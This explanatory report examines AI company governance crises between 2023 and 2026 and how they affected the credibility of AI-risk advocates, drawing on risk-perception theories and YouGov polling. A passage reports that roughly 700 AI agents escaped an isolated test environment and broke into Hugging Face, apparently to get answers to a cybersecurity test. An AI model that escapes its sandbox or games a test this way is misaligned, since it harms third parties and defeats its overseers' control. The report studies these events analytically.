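# How AI company governance crises change the credibility of warnings about AI risk

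## The crises, the people who warn about AI, and what credibility means

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have gone through a series of governance crises, meaning public upheavals over who controls a company or how it handles safety. Warnings about dangerous AI have figured in nearly all of them. The best known began in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive and took him back five days later. The latest, in the second half of 2026, include a resignation at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, three dismissals at OpenAI and a lawsuit by the state of California. People who had warned about AI, or who had ties to those who did, were central to most of these crises, and much of the public first heard of them that way. Whether a crisis made them more or less credible is a separate question from whether they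 were right, and the answer may differ between crises.

### Who the risk advocates are

Risk advocates are people and groups who argue in public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some are academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind current AI. Others work for nonprofits like the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The most radical are protest groups such as Stop AI, which formed in Oakland in 2024 and wants a ban on the most advanced systems. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

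Many people who warn about AI risk also work for AI companies. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. This makes credibility hard to assess, because an executive who warns about the company's own product can seem to be either admitting a danger or advertising how powerful the product is.

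Part of the field grew out of effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good they can per dollar or hour, which leads them to problems that other donors overlook. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a November 2023 column in the technology newsletter Platformer, explained that EA groups were early funders of research into the long-term consequences of AI and took up the subject long before large language models were widely available. Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in the movement, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director in 2021. She and another director, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had worked in the movement. Its reputation had already suffered from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX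 in 2022.

### Why OpenAI's board could fire its chief executive

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to Platformer, OpenAI's founders had also considered a government project and an ordinary startup, and rejected the startup because they did not want a single profit-seeking company to hold a superintelligent machine. Training large models then proved to cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 the laboratory set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and took money from investors, mainly Microsoft.

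The investors got a share of the profits, up to a cap, but no control. The nonprofit's directors kept control, and their duty was to its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity. AGI here means AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

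Three directors left the board during 2023, leaving six. Three of those were insiders: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, were independent. A majority required four votes, so the independents needed one insider. Sutskever joined them in November.

### The five days of November 2023

At about noon San Francisco time on Friday 17 November, the directors dismissed Altman on a video call. He had five or ten minutes' notice. The reason they gave publicly was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers also resigned.

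By Saturday the directors were already discussing Altman's return. They agreed in principle to resign and let him back, then missed the deadline. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision to fire Altman had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication.

Altman and Brockman came to the company's headquarters on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, mediated. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Shear announced that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, but he did not give their reason.

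On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board. Its other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat. Altman stayed off the board and agreed to an investigation of his conduct. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out and found in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board, and OpenAI released no written report of the investigation.

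During these five days the directors said almost nothing to explain themselves beyond one sentence about candour. Sutskever had told staff that the removal was necessary so that OpenAI would build AGI for everyone's benefit, and some took this to mean that the company was moving too fast. Lightcap and Shear said that safety was not the cause. Platformer observed at the time that the board's silence made Altman the hero of the story.

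### What the board's reasons turned out to be

Toner gave the first detailed account in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the directors, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed them about the company's few formal safety processes. Most of what has come out since comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether Altman had deceived anyone. The trial produced sworn testimony, but the witnesses had interests of their own, and Musk was a competitor of OpenAI.

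In 2023, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, a transcript of his questioning by lawyers on 1 October 2025, he confirmed that the memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also confirmed that he had thought Altman should be dismissed. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". At the trial, he said he had spent about a year collecting the evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

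The other directors gave similar accounts. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", and the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported her saying that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Altman rejected all this on the stand and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

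The clearest link between these crises and safety is a single episode at OpenAI, which had an internal safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Murati testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, but with weak support. He admitted in his deposition that he had heard the story from Murati, had never asked the lawyer concerned, and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

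Safety was among the reasons for the firing, as one of the subjects on which the directors believed Altman had misled them. Their complaint was about governance, so the firing was not a warning about a particular AI system. They had lost confidence in the person who was supposed to keep them informed, and they thought this intolerable at a company whose product might become dangerous. Press reports that week tied the firing to a secret project called Q*, which had supposedly made a worrying advance in mathematical reasoning, but in the testimony reported from the trial, the directors cited no such discovery and no imminent danger.

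The testimony also damages the board. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed this on the directors' inexperience. He said at the trial that he had signed the staff letter to try to save the company from destruction. Murati gave some of the harshest evidence against Altman, but she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In a podcast interview that came up at the trial and was quoted by California Insider, Altman said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work".

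OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to suggest another motive. She asked Sutskever about Toner's ties to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and an October 2023 article in which Toner had criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered that the article praised Anthropic, and he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He also recalled Toner telling executives after the firing that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. None of this shows that EA ties decided any vote. No one raised any such ties on Sutskever's part, and he had wanted Altman gone before the vote. But opponents can use this kind of material to allege hidden loyalties, and some journalists had blamed EA from the first weekend.

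Credibility has two parts, competence and honesty. The evidence now public supports the honesty of the directors of 2023, because the reason they gave for the dismissal on the first day matches what they swore to years later. It counts against their competence, because their own ally said they handled the dismissal poorly.

### The crises that followed

In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI much more capable than themselves. Leike wrote when he left that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team. The same month, reporters revealed that the company's exit agreements let it cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to promise never to disparage it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, and critics accused him of lying about that too. More safety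 staff left later in the year, and at the end of 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on it, told the jury in Musk's case that OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without such work.

In early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense over military use of its model Claude. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and it presents itself as the most safety-minded of the large AI companies. It would not permit Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and the contract ended. Employees of OpenAI, a competitor, signed an open letter about the dispute. The dispute tested whether a company would hold to a limit when doing so hurt its own interests, though it hardly involved the risk of extinction.

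On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing California's later complaint, reported that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 agents. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets. The damage was small, but nobody had instructed the agents to attack anyone, and risk advocates had been describing this sort of failure for years. In the same month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

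On 8 September 2026, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Other accounts differ by a day. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Others had left AI companies with similar words, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time colleagues who were staying backed the person leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was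 correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon also gave up his equity to leave. Anthropic was then preparing a stock market listing at a value that could approach $2 trillion, so he may have given up a lot of money, which makes it harder to suspect that he spoke for gain. Within days, lawmakers of both parties called for new rules.

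On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter a week later, and OpenAI answered it on 9 October. The company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, called this a breach of trust, and denied that the dismissals had to do with "safety concerns or speaking out". But Balesni said that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

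Korbak gave a more specific account, reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, even though talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter adds that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI did not say publicly what any of the three had disclosed, so outsiders have little besides the two sides' reputations to help them decide whom to believe.

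On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that the company endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about it. He says OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. He also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his allegation that it answered subpoenas with public documents and blog posts. Bonta is seeking civil penalties, the surrender of profits and court orders to change the company's practices. In a statement reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the state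 was singling the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards that followed the Hugging Face break-in. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Three kinds of crisis

These events show an audience different things. In a *failed intervention*, risk advocates or people linked to them use their power and fail. In an *insider break*, employees resign or are dismissed, and they speak out. In a *system incident*, an AI system does the kind of thing risk advocates had warned about, and nobody has to rely on an advocate's account of it.

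| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman and takes him back | Failed intervention |
| May 2024 | Sutskever, Leike and others leave OpenAI | Insider break |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms and loses the contract | Closest to a failed intervention |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | System incident |
| September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Insider break |
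| October 2026 | OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers becomes public | Insider break |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Consequence of a system incident |

The Pentagon dispute fits badly because Anthropic is a company with products to sell, and although it lost the contract, it kept to its position, which some people will count as a success. The events of 2026 are also connected. Marks cited the recent break-ins when he supported Coxon, and Korbak said he was told he was losing his job over how he communicated with the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It is therefore hard to attribute a change in public opinion that autumn to any one event.

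### Credibility, concern, salience and support for regulation

People who argue about the effects of these crises often confuse credibility, concern, salience and support for regulation. The four often change together, but each can change without the others. Credibility is how far an audience judges a speaker to be both competent and honest on a subject. It depends on the audience as well as the speaker, so the same person can gain it among engineers and lose it among senators. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk, whatever they think of those who warn about it. Salience is how much attention an issue gets compared with other issues. Support for regulation is how far people favour binding rules.

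In a November 2023 Platformer column, the writer thought that the board had got almost everything wrong and that the affair had made AI safety people look like "laughingstocks", but also that the directors had been right to worry. The advocates lost credibility with the writer as people who could run an organization, but the writer did not think the danger was any smaller.

People can become more concerned about AI without giving risk advocates credit for their warnings. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes models that behave unpredictably and deceptively, which is close to what risk advocates had long predicted. But it dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies" and treats the attack as the foreseeable result of careless testing. The office also brought the case under existing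 law, without needing new rules.

The week after Coxon's post is the clearest case of a change in salience. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which is a risk advocate and had reason to welcome such a finding. Experts, however, had been concerned for years. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan recalled, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question was about losing control of AI, close to the figure Hubinger gave in 2026. Coxon and his colleagues mainly increased the number of people paying attention that week.

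OpenAI increased its support for regulation while losing trust in some of its own safety staff. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 the company said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. By 1 October it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A company may back rules for its own reasons, such as hoping to shape them, without believing the employees who warn the loudest.

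## Why a crisis might raise or lower trust in those who warn

Theories of how people react to alarming events differ on whether a governance crisis should help or hurt the people who warn about AI. The main ones date from the 1970s to the 1990s and grew out of disputes over nuclear power, pollution and war. They were mostly meant to explain trust in the people who manage a hazard, or what governments choose to work on, so applying them to risk advocates takes some care.

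### Trust is easier to lose than to win

The argument that a crisis might lower trust comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) attributes conflicts over risk to distrust rather than to public ignorance or irrationality. Slovic thought modern democracies systematically produce distrust because people build trust slowly and can lose it through a single accident or lie.

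His evidence was a survey of 103 college students, who imagined a large nuclear power plant in their community and read 45 short news items about it. Some items were good news, such as a year without reported safety problems, and others were bad, such as officials covering up a possible safety problem. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7. They gave far more ratings of 7 to the bad items. The good news with the strongest effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal authority to shut it down.

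Slovic gave several reasons for this asymmetry. Bad events are usually specific, while good management mostly means that nothing happens. People also give bad events more weight, and they find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Distrust then sustains itself, because people avoid those they distrust and assume the worst about whatever they hear of them.

The asymmetry works against whoever the audience thinks was in charge. In November 2023 that was OpenAI's board, so the directors and anyone the public associates with them should lose trust quickly after a failed intervention. When an insider breaks with a company or one of its systems is involved in an incident, the company is in charge and should lose trust instead. Risk advocates do not automatically gain the trust that a company loses, but they do bring bad news, which is an advantage in Slovic's account.

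One objection is that the students were predicting their own reactions to imaginary events. The comparison was also uneven, since a cover-up is a more definite event than a quiet year, though Slovic could answer that real life is uneven in the same way. A harder problem is that people already have some level of trust when they hear the news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested the asymmetry in two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, and found that people's existing trust in the industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. An audience that already trusted OpenAI's directors had a reason to excuse them that an audience unfamiliar with them lacked.

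Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, concluded from more than fifty years of research that people trust those who seem similar to themselves, as well as those who seem competent and honest. An engineer who quits may therefore persuade other engineers more easily than a philanthropist would.

### Events that put a danger on the agenda

Political scientists have focused more on what governments do after a disaster. They call a sudden, rare and harmful event a "focusing event" if it draws attention to a problem. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such events can reveal present and future harms and mobilize people to fix the policy failures behind them.

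Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. The Exxon Valdez oil spill caused visible damage and ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill cleanups. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, which Birkland linked to its intangible effects and to a debate that was already polarized. The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the nuclear accident in that the harm from stolen data is hard to see. Whether the debate around it was also polarized depends on party politics in 2026.

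Attention alone rarely produces a law. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* divides policymaking into three streams, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes in current terms. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should address. In the policy stream, experts develop and compare solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood. Major change is likely only when the three streams come together and open a policy window.

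Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist beforehand. Risk advocates who have a proposal ready can therefore influence policy without relying much on trust. For example, a senator who needs a bill within a week may take one from a group even while doubting its predictions.

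In a later conference paper, Birkland himself questioned part of the theory, asking whether events really make a blurry problem clear, as the word "focusing" suggests. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. For example, risk advocates and California's attorney general explain the Hugging Face break-in differently.

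Critics also complain that researchers tend to identify a policy window only after a law has passed, which makes the theory hard to refute. Its defenders can reply that it is testable, because if Kingdon was right, most laws passed after a crisis should have been drafted before it.

### How a small incident can cause a large reaction

Some events cause alarm out of all proportion to their damage. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why, and Slovic was one of the co-authors. They compared society to a stereo receiver, which strengthens some signals and weakens others. The process runs roughly as follows:

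1. Something happens, and somebody reports it.
2. Scientists, companies, journalists, activists and friends pass the report on. They act as "amplification stations", each of which filters and reshapes what it receives. The effect depends on how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it carries.
3. People interpret what reaches them, using mental shortcuts, their own values and the opinions of their peers.
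4. They tolerate the risk or act against it, for instance through protests, lawsuits or demands for regulation.
5. These reactions have consequences of their own, which spread to other companies and technologies.

Experts can be the first to filter information about a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency studied ethylene dibromide, a cancer-causing fumigant, mainly in food and groundwater because the public was worried about those. The agency knew that leaded gasoline was another significant source, but the public heard little about the chemical in the air. AI companies have similar power over what outsiders learn, so California's allegation that OpenAI under-reported its incidents matters for credibility.

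The paper's most useful idea for AI is *signal value*, which is what an event suggests about dangers still to come. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider concern, because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm them far more if they conclude that nobody understands or controls it. The Hugging Face break-in fits the second case well.

Kasperson and colleagues also list events with high signal value and the message people take from each. When regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience, the message is that managers are concealing the risks and cannot be trusted. Leike and Coxon said something close to this outright. The message lowers trust in the company, but it may or may not raise trust in the person who resigned. Psychologists have approached that question by testing speakers who argue against their own interest.

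Distrust can also spread among those who warn about AI risk. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25 percent. After a failed intervention by OpenAI's board, risk advocates who had nothing to do with the board could lose credibility in the same way, particularly if the public sees EA as a single group.

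This theory's weakness is that it can accommodate almost any outcome. It explains rising concern as society amplifying the risk, and flat concern as society weakening it. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that it was only a "fledgling conceptual framework" and that it remained to be seen whether it could predict anything. Parts of it have since found support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which the perceived risk grew as people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain. That supports the second step of the process, but it does not help predict which resignations will make headlines.

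### Why attention fades

If a crisis alarms the public, the alarm may not last. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that most U.S. domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that society can solve the problem. They gradually realize what they would have to give up to solve it, and who benefits from things as they are. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before the cycle began, and institutions set up during the alarm usually survive.

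Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, it arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was not exciting in itself. Extinction from AI meets the first condition, since nobody has suffered it. It also fits the second, since AI brings large benefits to its users and investors. The third fits less well, because stories about machines escaping human control are exciting, and new incidents could keep reviving them.

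Downs relied on his own impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. But activity stayed above its old level afterwards. In a group of areas that included defence, welfare and transportation, it averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before.

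Peters and Hogwood's findings confirm Downs's point about the survival of institutions and make the outlook less gloomy for advocates. They are weak evidence of how long the public stays worried after a single resignation, because Peters and Hogwood counted organizations by decade, and governments can reorganize an agency without changing its policy. Critics of Downs add that a link to another issue can sustain attention. AI risk is already linked to cybersecurity through the Hugging Face break-in and to military policy through Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

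The cycle implies that a crisis should neither hurt nor help advocates' credibility for long, because once the public stops thinking about OpenAI's board, it also stops holding the board's failure against anyone. Politicians and donors, who follow the subject for a living, may remember much longer.

### When party leaders take sides

The political scientist John Zaller would first ask what politicians said about a crisis. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that people seldom hold fixed opinions about policy. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, they construct an answer on the spot from whatever ideas are most salient to them, and they differ greatly in how much political information they receive. In Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model, people receive messages, accept those that fit their loyalties, and sample from what they have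 accepted when a pollster asks for their opinion.

The effect of a crisis on trust depends on whether elites agree. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, support for the elite position rises with political knowledge when elites agree, but the best-informed people move furthest apart when elites disagree. American opinion on the Vietnam War shifted from the first pattern in 1964 to the second by 1970.

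A crisis could raise concern among all voters while leaders of both parties express alarm, then divide voters once one party decides that AI regulation is its opponents' cause. Trust in people who warn about AI risk could also divide. The political scientist Adam Berinsky has argued that people can also decide their position based on where a leader they support or dislike stands, so a single prominent politician might be enough to start the split.

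Critics object that this makes citizens too passive, since psychologists have shown that engaged people can argue against messages they dislike. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, replied that they can but rarely do so in politics. In a 2008 survey of registered voters, he found that the best-informed were the most consistently partisan, even on issues with no logical connection. Among the well-informed, 89 percent of those who wanted to stay in Iraq did not support government action on global warming, compared with 37 percent of those who wanted to pull out. Zaller accepted that such figures cannot prove that voters were following leaders, because voters might have reached these positions from their own values.

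Zaller also conceded that elites cannot easily shape some opinions, and that politicians often adjust their cues to what they expect voters to want. Gabriel Lenz's research had shown that voters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller dropped his earlier view that science-minded experts start new policy ideas, and instead credited interest groups, activists and political intellectuals. On this later account, risk advocates would do better to win allies inside both parties than to rely on their scientific standing.

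### How a failed intervention can strengthen the case for regulation

Altman's firing tested whether people inside a company could restrain it, and the attempt failed within days. Someone who thinks the directors were foolish can still conclude that a company's own board is a poor safeguard against a dangerous product. Toner and McCauley similarly argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves.

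The two effects partly work against each other. If the directors failed only because they were inexperienced, a better board might have succeeded, and the lesson is to choose better directors. Outside rules look more necessary if no board could have resisted Microsoft and nearly all of the staff, but then the directors deserve less of the blame. An audience can hold both views if it thinks the directors handled the firing badly and would probably have lost anyway. That reading is reasonable given the scale of the staff revolt and the testimony about a rushed process.

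Slovic's survey supports the same conclusion. The students responded best to an outside board that could shut the plant down. OpenAI's board, made up of insiders and independent directors, had seemed to have a similar power over the company. When that power failed, people lost a reason to trust the company but gained no reason to trust the directors who had tried to use it.

The argument for regulation can still fail to persuade. Some people will infer from a botched firing that there was never any danger. Others will worry that a new regulator would hire from the same circles as the old board. Among these people, lower trust in those who warn would also reduce support for regulation.

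### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Credibility of risk advocates | Concern about AI | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust asymmetry | Falls fast after a failed intervention and recovers slowly; gains little from a company's failures | Rises when the company loses trust | Rises when the company loses trust |
| Focusing events and policy windows | No clear change, but advocates with ready proposals gain influence | Rises after visible harm | Rises; laws follow if a proposal is ready and politics allows |
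| Social amplification | Can rise after an insider break or system incident; falls if stigma spreads from a failed intervention | Rises by more than the damage would suggest | Rises if people think nobody is in control |
| Issue-attention cycle | Changes briefly | Rises, then falls to somewhat above its old level | Weakens as costs become clear, though new institutions survive |
| Elite cues | Splits by party if leaders disagree about the advocates | Rises across parties if leaders agree, splits if they disagree | Follows the same pattern as concern |

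Some of these entries, such as those on concern and support under trust asymmetry, go beyond the original theories, but they are specific enough to test. A fall in trust in risk advocates in November 2023 that lasted into 2026 would favour Slovic's theory over Downs's. An equal rise in concern among Democrats and Republicans after party leaders had openly split over AI would count against Zaller's. A rise in concern after both the failed intervention of 2023 and the system incident of 2026 would fit several theories, so choosing between them would require polls that measure more than concern.

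## Polls that repeat the same question before and after a crisis

A poll taken after a crisis can show whether people changed their minds only if it can be compared with an earlier poll that used the same question. Most surveys of attitudes to AI cover a single point in time, according to Our World in Data, a site that collects long-run statistics.

Existing repeated polls measure concern about AI and, in a few cases, support for regulation. None of those discussed here measures trust in risk advocates. They can still show whether concern changed after a crisis, as most of the theories predict. A fall in concern after a failed intervention would be only indirect evidence that advocates had lost credibility.

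### YouGov's question about human extinction

The most useful American series comes from the polling firm YouGov. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, for a total of 46 percent.

The timing and the questionnaire both drew criticism. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development, and an earlier question in the poll quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It asked about the pause afterwards, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and did not ask people how concerned they were if they thought AI could not possibly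 end humanity. The total was again 46 percent, so the order of the questions seems to matter little.

YouGov (2023) repeated the question on 20 November, three days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, and found that 43 percent were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the lowest figure, 36 percent, a year later. Concern then recovered in later polls (YouGov, 2025; YouGov, 2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares people by ideology in September 2026.

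| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned | Governance crises since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 (20,810 adults) | 46% | |
| 7–11 April 2023 (1,000 adult citizens) | 46% | None |
| 20 November 2023 (1,989 adults) | 43% | OpenAI's board fires Altman |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 (1,110 adults) | 36% | Altman returns; Sutskever, Leike and others leave OpenAI |
| March 2025 | 37% | None |
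| 27–30 June 2025 (1,112 adult citizens) | 43% | None |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 (1,099 adult citizens) | 45% | Anthropic loses its Pentagon contract |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |

Questions with different wording do not belong in this table, even when they look similar. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. Placing that figure between the June 2025 and spring 2026 results would make it look as if concern had dipped and recovered, when only the question had changed.

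People's answers also depend on what a question brings to mind. In the second poll of April 2023, 43 percent were concerned about human extinction from any cause, fewer than were concerned about extinction from AI alone, even though the first category includes the second. YouGov's explanation was that people can imagine a disaster more easily when given a specific cause. The question also doesn't distinguish people who think extinction is likely from those who only think it would be terrible. For both reasons, changes in the answers are more informative than their level.

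### Whether the fall in November 2023 was real

Concern fell by three points between April and November 2023. Polls interview only a sample of the population, so two polls will usually differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind. The standard error measures the typical size of this accidental difference. For a change between two separate polls, it depends on the share who gave the answer and the number of respondents in each:

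√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 20,810 + 0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,989) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

By convention, a change is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, because chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. The three-point fall is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is significant. The huge April sample reduces the standard error less than its size suggests, because the smaller November poll contributes more than nine-tenths of the sum under the square root.

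This calculation assumes simple random sampling, in which everyone has the same chance of selection. YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of volunteers and weights their answers so that groups with too few respondents count for more. In its spring 2026 poll, the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one person could count almost a hundred times as much as another. Uneven weights make a sample less informative, and the *design effect* measures by how much. With a design effect of 2, a poll of 1,989 people would be only as precise as a simple random sample of about 995. The standard error of the change would rise to 1.6 points, and the three-point fall, at only 1.8 standard errors, would no longer be significant.

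The fall is statistically significant only if the design effect is below about 1.7. When the weights average one, a common approximation of the design effect is one plus the square of their standard deviation. This gives 1.65 for the spring 2026 poll and 1.72 for a poll of 1,128 people that YouGov (2025) ran in August 2025. If the weights in November 2023 were similar, the fall was almost exactly on the borderline of significance. Each total is also the sum of two rounded percentages, so the unrounded fall could be anywhere from about one point to five.

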